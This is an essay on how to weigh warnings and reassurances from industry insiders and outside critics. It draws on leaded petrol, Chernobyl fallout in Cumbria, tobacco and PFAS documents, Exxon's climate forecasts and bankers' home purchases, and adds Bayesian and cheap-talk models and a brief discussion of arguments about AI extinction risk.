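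A company that keeps its safety tests confidential fails the first condition, however honest its scientists are, and a campaign group that never revises its claims fails the second. Longino gives a reason to listen to critics and answer them, but not necessarily to believe them.

Familiarity can also keep insiders from questioning their assumptions. Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* cites the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which named complacency among executives, engineers and government overseers as a major cause.

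### Patterson, Kehoe and leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. Robert Kehoe was the leading American authority on lead and health for the next four decades. He was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that depended heavily on industry money.

Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, including villagers in Mexico who lived far from traffic, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. His experiments on volunteers suggested that the body got rid of most of the lead it took in. He held that nobody suffered lead poisoning below about 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. Anyone who wanted leaded petrol banned would have to show harm below that level, and few laboratories besides his were equipped to look for it.

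Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident. In 1956 he published the first accurate age of the Earth, about 4.55 billion years, worked out from lead in meteorites. Lead from the air and laboratory equipment had kept contaminating his samples, so he had to develop unusually clean methods. When he turned to the oceans, he found much more lead near the surface than in deep water, a sign that most of it had arrived recently.

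In 1965 Patterson argued that experts had confused typical lead levels with natural ones. He estimated from the amounts of lead in rocks and sea water that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors had. Kehoe's villagers were a poor comparison group because their food and dishes contained lead too. Many laboratories' measurements were also unreliable because lead from the laboratories had contaminated the samples.

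The journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's article. Kehoe thought Patterson badly ignorant of biology, a criticism Ballantyne might make of a trespasser, but recommended publication so that others could refute him publicly. The American Petroleum Institute had funded some of Patterson's research, which made him partly an insider, and it did not renew the funding. In June 1966 both men testified before a Senate subcommittee, where Kehoe maintained that there was no evidence that leaded petrol endangered the public.

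Three years later, Patterson and two colleagues reported that snow in Greenland contained about 200 times as much lead as ice from around 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940. The National Research Council nevertheless left him off its 1971 panel on lead in the air.

American regulators began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it damaged the catalytic converters in new cars. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans during those years, which may explain part of the fall, but a fall that large means most of the lead in people's blood could not have been natural. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses 3.5 micrograms per 100 millilitres, less than a twentieth of Kehoe's threshold, to identify children with unusually high exposure.

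Patterson was right about how much lead people were absorbing, but he had little direct evidence that ordinary amounts harmed them. That evidence came from medical researchers such as Herbert Needleman, who in 1979 linked lead in children's baby teeth to lower intelligence test scores. Kehoe's complaint about trespassing was therefore partly fair. But Patterson was better than Kehoe at measuring tiny amounts of lead, and the dispute depended on such measurements. His independence also mattered, because he continued his work after the oil industry stopped funding it.

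### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The Cumbrian sheep farmers whom Collins and Evans discuss had no laboratory and much less standing than Patterson. *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* (Waldman, 2026) tells their story, drawing on Brian Wynne's research. In early May 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills. On 6 May Kenneth Baker, the environment secretary, told Parliament that there was no risk to health in the United Kingdom. A week later he said that the incident might be regarded as over by the end of that week.

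By the end of the month, government tests had found dangerously high levels of caesium in lamb. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in Cumbria and North Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks. Its scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium so that new grass would be clean. When levels failed to fall, the scientists advised farmers to hold on to their sheep for a few more weeks. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

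The scientists had relied on studies of alkaline clay, but the Cumbrian hills have acidic, peaty soil. In wet peat, caesium stays mobile and keeps returning to the grass. The farmers warned that fencing in sheep used to roaming would ruin the scientists' experiments, and the scientists ignored them. Officials also suggested moving flocks to cleaner pasture in the valleys, which was impractical.

This case supports Longino's point about shared assumptions better than it supports suspicion of paid experts. The government's scientists were not selling anything, while the farmers lost money from the ban. The farmers did not need to understand caesium to be useful. A soil scientist might have caught the error about peat, but only someone who kept sheep on those hills was likely to see the problem with the fences.

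Waldman compares the farmers with the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat hit by fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954. The boat was outside the official danger zone, but the bomb was about twice as powerful as its designers had predicted. Eighteen days after the test, the United States made the zone eight times larger. American physicians said the 23 men would recover within a month. Japanese physicians doubted it, and one of the men died that September, although the cause of death was disputed.

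### Replies on behalf of insiders

Recruitment affects critics as well, because people who fear a technology are more likely to join a campaign against it, and a campaigner who stops being afraid may leave. In *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues asked several groups in Colorado and New Mexico about the temporary storage of nuclear waste. Among members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, 67 per cent saw "a lot" of risk or "extreme" risk, compared with 59 per cent of the general public, 36 per cent of members of business associations and 31 per cent of scientists. Defenders of insiders can fairly ask why business people should be distrusted for their interests when Sierra Club members' views are further from the scientists'.

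Rothman and Lichter (1987) hypothesise in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that worry about new technologies among some elite groups partly stands in for ideological criticism of American society. People now make a similar charge about AI safety researchers. Critics can also have donors to please, books to sell and audiences that expect alarm.

Martin holds that society benefits from open debate even when the critics turn out to be wrong. That may be so, but it doesn't help a listener decide which critics to believe. His book includes a chapter by an opponent of water fluoridation, a practice that most dental organisations still support. Any dissenter can tell a story of vested interests and suppressed dissent, as Linus Pauling could when medical researchers rejected his claims about vitamin C.

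Critics also often lack the data and training they need. In the American survey of chemical risks, fewer than a quarter of the national public sample recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer later. Toxicologists know that the risk depends heavily on the amount. Patterson got around the shortage of data by taking his own measurements, but most critics of a company's product cannot do that without the company's help.

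Another weakness of the surveys is that a difference between groups does not show which group is biased. Industry toxicologists may be too relaxed about chemicals, or academics too anxious, or both. The British toxicologists also judged the results of four animal studies of one chemical, and only eight of the 312 agreed with an American expert panel on all four. With so much disagreement, it would be arbitrary to treat the university view as correct and measure industry's bias against it.

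A better test is whether a group applies the same standard to welcome and unwelcome results. In the Canadian survey, about 68 per cent of industry toxicologists and 72 per cent of academics agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. When the question was specifically about animals that had developed cancer, agreement fell by 26 points in industry and 13 among academics. In Britain it fell by 22 points in industry and rose slightly among academics.

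When a test found cancer, a result that a manufacturer would not want, academic toxicologists' confidence dropped much less than that of toxicologists in industry. There is good reason to distrust such tests, since the animals often receive very high doses, which can cause tumours by damaging cells in ways that small doses would not. Most British toxicologists agreed that this makes the studies overstate the risk to humans. Those in industry may have seen it happen more often, since they do more testing, but academics know about high doses too.

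## Two other views: weigh who gains, or judge only the argument

It is hard to dismiss a chemical company's toxicologist who reports that the company's product causes cancer as an industry mouthpiece. Some people would generalize from this and ask whether a statement serves the person making it, paying little attention to whether that person is an insider or an outside critic. Others think that asking who gains is a distraction. Whether a chemical causes cancer doesn't depend on who profits from saying so, and in their view a listener should examine the evidence and ignore the speaker.

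### Confessions in court

American courts apply a version of the test of interest. They normally expect witnesses to testify in person, under oath and open to cross-examination. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, makes an exception for some people who cannot or will not testify. The court may hear what such a person said elsewhere if the statement was so damaging to their finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

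This exception guards against lies but not honest mistakes, since people can sincerely believe damaging things that are false. For example, a cook may sincerely confess to starting a fire by leaving the stove on and still be mistaken.

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), had to decide how much of a confession the exception covers. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car rented by Reginald Harris. Harris admitted carrying the drugs, said they belonged to Fredel Williamson, and then refused to testify at Williamson's trial. The court held that only the remarks that damaged Harris himself could qualify. By admitting that he knew about the cocaine, Harris gave up his only possible defence. Naming Williamson did him little harm and may have helped him, because minor members of a drug conspiracy often get shorter sentences, especially if they help catch the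 leaders. Justice O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," and Harris later admitted inventing parts of his first story.

Justice Ginsburg and three colleagues would have excluded the whole confession. Police had caught Harris with the drugs, so denying everything was hopeless, and even the statements that seemed to incriminate him may have been his best option.

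A listener can split a warning into separate claims in the same way. Suppose an engineer says that a reactor has a design flaw and that the managers ignored reports of it. The engineer may lose a job for revealing the flaw, but blaming the managers protects the engineer's reputation, so the test of interest supports the first claim more than the second.

Courts don't rely on interest alone, either. An amendment to the rule requires judges in criminal cases to weigh any independent evidence for or against the statement, which some courts had refused to do.

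### When talk is cheap

Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from someone who knows more but wants something different. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a better-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because sending them has no direct effect on how either side fares. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and that the receiver can learn more when the two want similar things.

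Suppose, for example, that a product's danger is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a regulator wants the level of precautions to match it. An insider knows the danger but wants precautions 0.1 lower than the regulator does. Exact reports cannot work, because if the regulator believed them, the insider would take 0.1 off every figure. The regulator would learn to add it back, and the insider would then take off more.

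The insider can report honestly using two vague messages, "low" for any danger up to 0.7 and "high" for anything above it. The regulator sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". When the danger is exactly 0.7, the insider would like precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from both. Below 0.7 the insider prefers the result of saying "low", and above it the result of saying "high", so there is no reason to lie. But if the insider wanted precautions to be lower than the regulator does by 0.25 or more, the regulator could learn nothing from any message.

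In this example, the warning is more precise because it narrows the danger to between 0.7 and 1, while the reassurance only narrows it to between 0 and 0.7.

According to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a listener learns nothing from talk if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. A spokesperson who would call a product safe whatever the tests showed is one example. A warning that could get an engineer fired isn't cheap talk, so it can reveal more than the model allows.

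### Advice against a known leaning

Advisers with known leanings are most informative when they recommend the opposite. The political scientist Randall Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argued that a rational decision maker may benefit from consulting biased sources. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy. When an adviser who usually favours a kind of policy opposes it, leaders learn something about its dangers that a neutral adviser could not have told them.

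Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on Calvert's work with a model that is easy to illustrate with numbers. A minister must approve or reject a project whose value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. An adviser knows the value but favours such projects, counting each as 8 points better than it is. The adviser therefore says "yes" unless the value is below −8, so a "yes" raises the minister's estimate only from 0 to 1, while a "no" lowers it to −9.

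But the enthusiast says "no" only one time in ten. Suppose the minister also likes such projects, by 3 points, and so wants to reject any worth less than −3. The enthusiast would still recommend those worth between −8 and −3. Letterie and Swank show that the best adviser is one whose leaning matches the minister's. With these numbers, a like-minded adviser improves the minister's average result by about 1.2 points compared with no advice, while the enthusiast improves it by 0.6. An adviser who dislikes such projects by 8 points is useless, because they say "no" so often that the minister would go ahead despite it.

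A public that waits for an industry's most loyal defenders to warn of a danger is like the minister with the enthusiastic adviser. It can trust their warnings, but it will get no warning of many real dangers.

These models mostly assume that the adviser already has the facts. In Che and Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2007), advisers decide how hard to look for them. An adviser who disagrees with the decision maker has more reason to search for evidence but reveals less of what they find. Che and Kartik conclude that some disagreement is still worth having. Similarly, a campaigner may read an industry's safety filings more closely than anyone else but publish only the alarming pages.

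*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) comes closer to the choice between insiders and critics. In its model, a leader can consult an adviser who shares the leader's aims but knows less, one who knows more but is more biased, or both. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the less-informed one, because this keeps the better-informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the better-informed adviser instead. So whether to consult an insider with a conflict of interest depends on how large the conflict is and how much more the insider knows.

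There is some evidence that ordinary people allow for bias. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns to compare newspaper readers' voting intentions before and after their paper endorsed a candidate. They estimated that the *New York Times* had a 90 per cent chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000, and that its endorsement won over less than 1 per cent of its readers. Surprising endorsements by the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* won over about 3 per cent. The result weakened when they allowed for separate trends at each newspaper. They also measured only whether readers discounted predictable advice, not whether the surprising advice was any better. Newspapers' leanings are also unusually well known, whereas few people could say which way a particular toxicologist leans.

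### A worked example

The likelihood ratio combines these ideas in one calculation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new product is seriously dangerous. If it is seriously dangerous, the probability that an insider will warn the public is 0.30, since many insiders would not notice the danger or would keep quiet. If it is not, the probability is 0.03, since a few insiders will be mistaken or have a grudge.

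A warning then has a ratio of 0.30/0.03, or 10. The odds of danger were 1 to 9 and become 10 to 9, a probability of about 53 per cent. Silence or a reassurance has a ratio of 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72, and lowers the probability only to about 7 per cent.

The sizes of the two changes are linked. The economist Robin Hanson's *Calibrate Your Ad Response* explains that people who expect a message to raise their estimate must lower it when the message doesn't come, so that the expected change is zero. Warnings are rare here, so each one changes the estimate a lot, while silence, which the listener expected, changes it only a little.

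Now suppose that insiders gain from warning, perhaps through publicity or investment, and so warn about harmless products with probability 0.20. The ratio falls to 1.5, and a warning raises the probability of danger only to about 14 per cent. The table also includes a campaigner who warns about most new products.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance after silence or reassurance |
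|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider who gains nothing by warning | 0.30 | 0.03 | 53% | 7% |
| Insider who gains by warning | 0.30 | 0.20 | 14% | 9% |
| Campaigner | 0.90 | 0.60 | 14% | 3% |

The campaigner's warning deserves no more trust than a warning from the insider who gains by it. But if a campaigner looks into a product and finds nothing to complain about, that is more reassuring than either insider's word.

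The drop from 53 to 14 per cent depends on the reward tempting only people who have nothing to report. If it also made insiders more likely to speak when they had seen a real danger, raising 0.30 to 0.60, the ratio would be 3 and a warning would raise the probability to 25 per cent.

### Ten warnings from one report

If ten insiders reached their views independently and each gave a warning with a ratio of 10, the danger would be almost certain. But if nine of them relied on a test report that the tenth wrote, their ratios cannot simply be multiplied, because each new warning has to be judged given the earlier ones. If the nine would repeat the report whether or not it was right, as Goldman's disciple repeats the guru, each of their warnings has a ratio of 1, and the probability of danger stays at 53 per cent.

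They may do slightly better if they read the report with some care. Suppose each would repeat it with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.90 if it is not. Each repetition then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by about 1.06, and all nine together raise the probability from 53 to about 64 per cent. A single insider who ran a separate test, and whose warning multiplied the odds by 10, would raise it from 53 to 92 per cent.

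Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, illustrates the general point with a garden sprinkler. If the sprinkler is running, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. If it is night, the chance is 9 per cent, because the sprinkler is sometimes on at night. If it is night and the sprinkler is running, the chance is still 90 per cent, because the time of day affects the pavement only by changing how likely the sprinkler is to be on. Similarly, once a listener knows what is in the test report, it matters little how many people have read it.

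Silence can mislead in the same way. If twenty insiders could each speak freely and none warned, the probability of danger in the example would fall from 10 per cent to about 1 in 6,000. But if one confidentiality agreement keeps all twenty quiet, a listener learns little more from their silence than from the silence of one.

### Reading a speaker's interests

Weighing interests works only if the listener can tell what they are, which is often difficult. In the example, the result is 53 or 14 per cent depending on the speaker's interests. People dispute, for instance, whether AI companies gain from warning about their own products. The same statement can also be against a speaker's financial interest but good for their standing. A researcher who resigns in protest loses a salary, but may gain a book contract and the respect of new colleagues.

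A damaging admission can also look harmless. In the Williamson case, Justice Scalia imagined a robber who says that he lawfully bought a gun and parked his blue Edsel outside a bank with the keys in the ignition. Only someone who knows about the robbery would see that the remark is damaging. An outsider could just as easily miss the importance of an engineer's remark that the laboratory tested a part only at room temperature.

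Speakers can also exploit the test. If companies know that admissions make people trust them, they can admit a small fault to make a large reassurance more believable. This is the mixture of falsehood and truth that Justice O'Connor described, and it is a good reason to judge each claim separately.

### Judging the argument alone

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that racing to build AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. Some readers suspect that AI executives warn of such dangers to attract investment. On the book's website, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* replies that questions about the executives' motives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave." Yudkowsky and Soares concede that motives are slightly relevant to how far to trust the executives, but ask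 readers to judge the arguments about AI itself.

Philosophers call it the *genetic fallacy* to judge a belief by its origin instead of its content. The term probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study shows that her constituents would not otherwise elect her. It would be a fallacy to conclude from this that the position is wrong, just as it would be to conclude that it is right if it had cost her campaign donations.

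Klement also explains when a belief's origins matter. A reliable process, such as looking at a cat from a few feet away in daylight, gives us good reason to think the resulting belief is true. But an unreliable process is not normally a reason to think a belief false. A toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is right about half the time. A belief's source counts against it only if the source is wrong more often than right, like a teenager determined to disagree with their parents about everything.

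In the worked example, a warning from an insider who gains by giving it still raises the probability of danger from 10 to 14 per cent. A warning from someone who would give it whatever the facts leaves the probability at 10. So anyone who decides that a danger is probably imaginary because people profit from warning about it has pushed the estimate below 10 per cent without any evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about that, but a listener who has only a warning to go on still needs to know whether it raises the probability to 53 per cent or only to 14, and that depends on the speaker's motives.

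They themselves argue partly from motives. In the same reply, they point out that researchers with no company to promote, including the two of them, were warning about AI years before today's AI companies existed. This is a fair point, but it matters only if a speaker's interests are relevant.

### When a listener cannot judge the argument

Yudkowsky used the sprinkler example to defend giving arguments more weight than authority. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener should at first trust the geologist far more. But if both then give equally good technical cases, and their references check out, the geologist's fame hardly matters. Expertise is evidence because experts tend to have good arguments, so a listener who already has the arguments learns little more from knowing who is an expert.

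This only works if the listener can follow the technical case, as Yudkowsky says. He adds that good authorities are more likely to know of counter-evidence, and that judging whether one step of an argument follows from another can take thirty years' experience. Hanson replied under the essay that people rarely present full technical cases to audiences that can understand them, and that the published arguments are often a small part of what convinced the speaker. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky named global warming as a subject where people would do worse trying to check the evidence themselves than trying to work out which authority to trust.

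A reader who joined the discussion in 2024 added that audiences often think they understand an argument when they don't, and that popular cranks explain themselves better than most experts. This is close to Levy's worry about well-prepared debaters. Such mistaken confidence is harder to fix than plain ignorance, because people who know they can't follow an argument can look for someone who can.

A listener who understands every available argument may still be missing the best reply, because nobody has written it yet. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that in the early to mid-2000s, supporters of a "fast take-off", in which AI would pass human ability very quickly, had not yet dealt with many possible counter-arguments. When other people later published arguments for a slower take-off, a number of readers moved significantly towards that view.

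In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, Yudkowsky and Soares again advise readers to compare the arguments and treat any explanation of why experts disagree as an afterthought. Yet they also take the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature, which is a conclusion about AI drawn from who believes what. That conclusion seems reasonable, and a layperson could reach it without following the technical dispute.

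A layperson can follow some arguments about danger, such as Feynman's objection to the O-rings' "safety factor of three", but in 1985 the public had not heard about the erosion and so could not have judged such an argument. While the evidence stays inside a company or agency, outsiders have to rely on people's word, and to consider who is speaking, what they have been right about before and what they stand to gain.

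### Questions that the evidence has to answer

Whether a listener does best to trust insiders, trust outside critics, weigh interests or judge the argument depends on several questions of fact:

- **Do insiders know about the dangers of their products?** If they don't, their warnings and reassurances are worth little, however honest they are.
- **Do they say what they know?** The example assumed that insiders would warn about 30 per cent of real dangers. If the true figure is 3 per cent, their silence means almost nothing.
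- **Does money change what researchers find, as well as what they say?** If it does, bias gets into the published evidence, and a listener who ignores motives and studies only the arguments will absorb it.
- **How often are outside critics wrong?** A critic's independence doesn't help much if most of their warnings are false alarms.
- **What if there is no record?** For a catastrophe that has never happened, nobody can count how often insiders or critics were right, and even the 10 per cent that the example started from is hard to justify.

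## What insiders knew: tobacco, oil and housing finance

Lawsuits, leaks and public records sometimes reveal, years later, what insiders privately believed about a danger. Scientists at cigarette, oil and chemical companies often knew about harms that their employers denied in public. But most of the bankers who turned American mortgages into securities before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 seem not to have expected house prices to fall sharply, and many bought more property shortly before the crash. An outsider hearing reassurances from both groups would have struggled to tell which was hiding something.

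### Cigarette companies and their chemists

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker RJ Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers on smoking and cancer and concluded that studies of patients tended to confirm a link between long, heavy smoking and lung cancer. Three years later another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, found that smoke from the company's Camel cigarettes contained several polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of chemicals that includes known causes of cancer. Rodgman wrote that the company needed a way to remove the hydrocarbons. In 1958 a scientist from British American Tobacco visited leading researchers in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one of them believed smoking causes lung cancer.

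The companies told the public something else. In January 1954 five of them, including Reynolds, placed an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. They assured an estimated 43 million readers that they believed their products were not harmful to health. In 1971 the chairman of Philip Morris said on television that the company did not believe cigarettes were hazardous. When fifth graders at a New York school asked Reynolds about smoking, the company wrote to their principal in 1990 that scientists did not know what caused the diseases associated with it.

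In October 1999, Philip Morris finally acknowledged on its website an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer and other serious diseases. Four months later, it told US financial regulators that the statement was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

Some executives may have believed the early denials. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, said that many of its officials in 1953 expected the claims about lung cancer to turn out false. Such a belief is plausible for 1954, when much of the evidence was new, but much less plausible for 1971. By then, a 1961 memo at the cigarette maker Liggett and Myers had listed cancer-causing materials in tobacco, and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

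Teague stayed at Reynolds for 35 years and became its director of research and development. Apparently a chemist could hold the unwelcome opinion and still do well there, as long as he didn't share it outside the company.

Many of these memos became known because lawyers suing the industry were looking for damaging documents. The memos prove that some senior scientists knew of the dangers, but they can't show what proportion of the industry's scientists agreed.

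### What the industry's grantees believed

In 1954 the cigarette companies set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, that gave grants to university scientists. *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, published in Science in 1996, quotes a memo from the public relations firm that ran the council in its first years. The firm wrote that the purpose of any activity at that stage "should be reassurance of the public". By 1994 the council had given more than $243 million to 1,038 researchers.

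In *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards*, Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues (1991) asked the council's grantees for their views. The vast majority believed that smoking is an addiction that causes a wide range of serious and often fatal diseases. According to Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*, 93 per cent "strongly believe" that smoking causes most deaths from lung cancer.

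The survey covers only the scientists who replied, and those who were uneasy about the money may have been more likely to reply. But the two groups' response rates would have to differ greatly for a minority to make up 93 per cent of the replies.

The result is weak evidence about smoking. In a 1989 survey, only about one grantee in six said their research had anything to do with smoking and health. Many of the others worked on subjects such as genes and cell receptors and had presumably learned about lung cancer from the same journals as everyone else, so their agreement adds little to the published evidence. The survey is much better evidence about the industry's reassurances, because even the scientists the industry funded did not believe them.

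Most of the public never heard what the grantees thought. The council's president, James Glenn, told Congress in 1994 that no one had been able to demonstrate that smoking "per se, causes any diseases". He named prestigious institutions the council had funded and pointed out that three grantees had later won Nobel Prizes. One of the three, Harold Varmus, told Science that his laboratory was deeply in debt when he took the money, and that he hadn't wanted the companies "laying claim to me". A committee at Massachusetts General Hospital concluded that the council had exploited its grantees' reputations without interfering directly in their research.

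The council had defenders, including many grantees who said they had felt no pressure. Harmon McAllister, its former scientific director, testified for the cigarette companies when the US government sued them. In *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, the lawyers raised a 1980 letter in which a Philip Morris scientist listed subjects to avoid, including attempts to link smoking to human disease. McAllister replied that the council had apparently never received the letter and had funded such research anyway. The Surgeon General's reports from 1966 to 1994 cited council-funded articles about 450 times. Some of the council's grantees did the research behind the main theory of how smoking contributes to emphysema.

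This is a fairly good defence of the grants, but it makes Glenn's testimony look worse. If the council had funded research that helped explain how smoking damages the lungs, its president was in a poor position to say in 1994 that nobody had shown that smoking causes disease.

The defence also doesn't cover everything the council paid for. Between 1966 and 1991, about $18 million went to 139 "special projects", which cigarette companies and their lawyers chose without the council's scientific review. After reading some of the related documents in a smoker's lawsuit, Judge H. Lee Sarokin concluded in 1992 that the companies saw a legal advantage in having lawyers handle this work, because they thought lawyer-client privilege would let them keep any hazards it revealed secret. The epidemiologist Theodor Sterling, who received more of this money than anyone else, said he had not known until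 recently that lawyers were involved.

*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* credits whistleblowers and litigation with releasing the industry's internal documents. A legal settlement in 1998 dissolved the council. By then doctors could learn little new about lung cancer from the documents, since the Surgeon General had used published research to link smoking to the disease in 1964. But the documents showed that the companies had not meant what they said, which mattered to juries and to anyone deciding whether to believe the companies' next reassurance.

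### Exxon's forecasts and the chemical makers' tests

Exxon began its own research on climate change in the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes examined the company's internal documents from 1977 to 2002, along with scientific papers that its staff wrote or co-wrote. They compared the global temperature projections in this material with what happened, both directly and after adjusting for any difference between the greenhouse-gas levels the forecasters had assumed and the actual levels.

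Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on the comparison. On average they implied warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04, about the same as university and government scientists projected.

Supran and his co-authors also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and one no better than assuming no change scores zero. For example, a prediction of 0.15°C of warming per decade would score 75 per cent if the true figure were 0.20°C. The company's projections averaged about 72 per cent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

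Exxon's public position was different. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. In 2000, after Exxon merged with Mobil, he said scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions.

"Exxon knew" slightly overstates what the company's scientists had in the early 1980s. They had a reasonable forecast with a wide margin of error, and nobody could be sure then that it would prove so accurate. They had also taken some of their projections from outside researchers' models, so they agreed with those researchers partly because they were repeating them. But Raymond was wrong about the temperature record, and he called prediction hopeless after his own company had been making predictions for two decades.

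ExxonMobil denies misleading people. It has pointed to a New York judge's 2019 ruling that the state had not proved the company deceived investors. That case was about how the company accounted for the future cost of climate regulation, and it did not decide whether Raymond's remarks matched what the scientists had told management.

Exxon's scientists published much of their work in journals, and other climate scientists were saying the same things publicly. As with tobacco, someone who ignored the company and listened to independent researchers would have learned about the danger without seeing any internal memos.

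PFAS are a family of very long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans and waterproof fabrics, and few people outside the companies that made them were testing them. *The Devil They Knew*, a 2023 paper by Nadia Gaber, Lisa Bero and Tracey Woodruff, examines 39 documents from the manufacturers DuPont and 3M, dated between 1961 and 2006. In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist for Teflon products reported that the materials could enlarge rats' livers at low doses. By 1970 a laboratory report described one of the chemicals as highly toxic when inhaled. Gaber and her colleagues estimate that public health researchers learned this about forty years later.

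In 1980 the companies learned that two of eight pregnant workers exposed to a PFAS chemical had given birth to children with defects. Eight pregnancies are far too few to prove a cause, but the two defects were a good reason to look further and to tell the other workers. The next year, DuPont stated in an internal memo that it knew of no evidence that the chemical caused birth defects.

The documents came out mainly because a West Virginia farmer with dying cattle sued DuPont in 1999. Like the tobacco papers, they were selected by the company's opponents, and 39 documents over 45 years are an incomplete record. But they contained test results that no outside critic could have found in a library.

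### Bankers who bet on their own houses

From 2000 to 2006 average house prices in 20 large American cities doubled, then fell by more than 30 per cent. Banks had bundled large numbers of home loans and sold investors a share of the repayments, a business called *securitisation*. When prices fell and borrowers defaulted, many of these securities lost most of their value.

The official US inquiry into the financial crisis reported in 2011 that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". A dissenting report in the same volume said that warning signs are most visible in hindsight. Lawsuits have since uncovered e-mails in which people who issued mortgage securities called them garbage, so it was natural to suspect that the bankers, like the cigarette companies, had known of the danger all along.

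Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested what bankers believed about the housing market by looking at the homes the bankers bought for themselves. A banker may have good reasons to praise a mortgage security at work, but gains nothing by overpaying for a house, and loses a lot of money if wrong about the market.

The study sampled 400 people from the attendance list of the securitisation industry's main conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and deliberately included many from the firms most associated with the crisis. Most were vice presidents and managing directors, and the group's work included pricing and trading mortgage securities. Property records showed what each person had bought and sold since 2000.

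The first comparison group was 400 analysts who covered large American companies other than housebuilders. They worked for similar financial firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. The second was 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property, matched to the bankers by age and place of work.

If the bankers had seen the crash coming, they might have sold homes in 2004–2006. Timing a market is hard and moving house is a nuisance, so Cheng and his co-authors also checked whether the bankers at least avoided buying second homes or trading up to more expensive ones. The table shows transactions per 100 homeowners.

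| | Securitisation bankers | Company analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second home or traded up, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The bankers sold no more homes than the analysts or lawyers. Each year's sales figures cover only a handful of homes, so the small differences between the groups mean little. But the bankers bought more in all three years. In 2005, after adjustment for age and for whether people already owned a second home, their lead over the analysts was statistically significant, though their lead over the lawyers was not. Their lead over the analysts was larger still in Southern California, where the boom was more extreme than in New York, but that comparison included only 52 people.

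A third test compared each person's results with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they had in 2000. By the end of 2010, trading had left the bankers 2.7 percentage points further behind that benchmark than the analysts. The bankers also did 1.8 points worse than the lawyers, but that difference could be due to chance.

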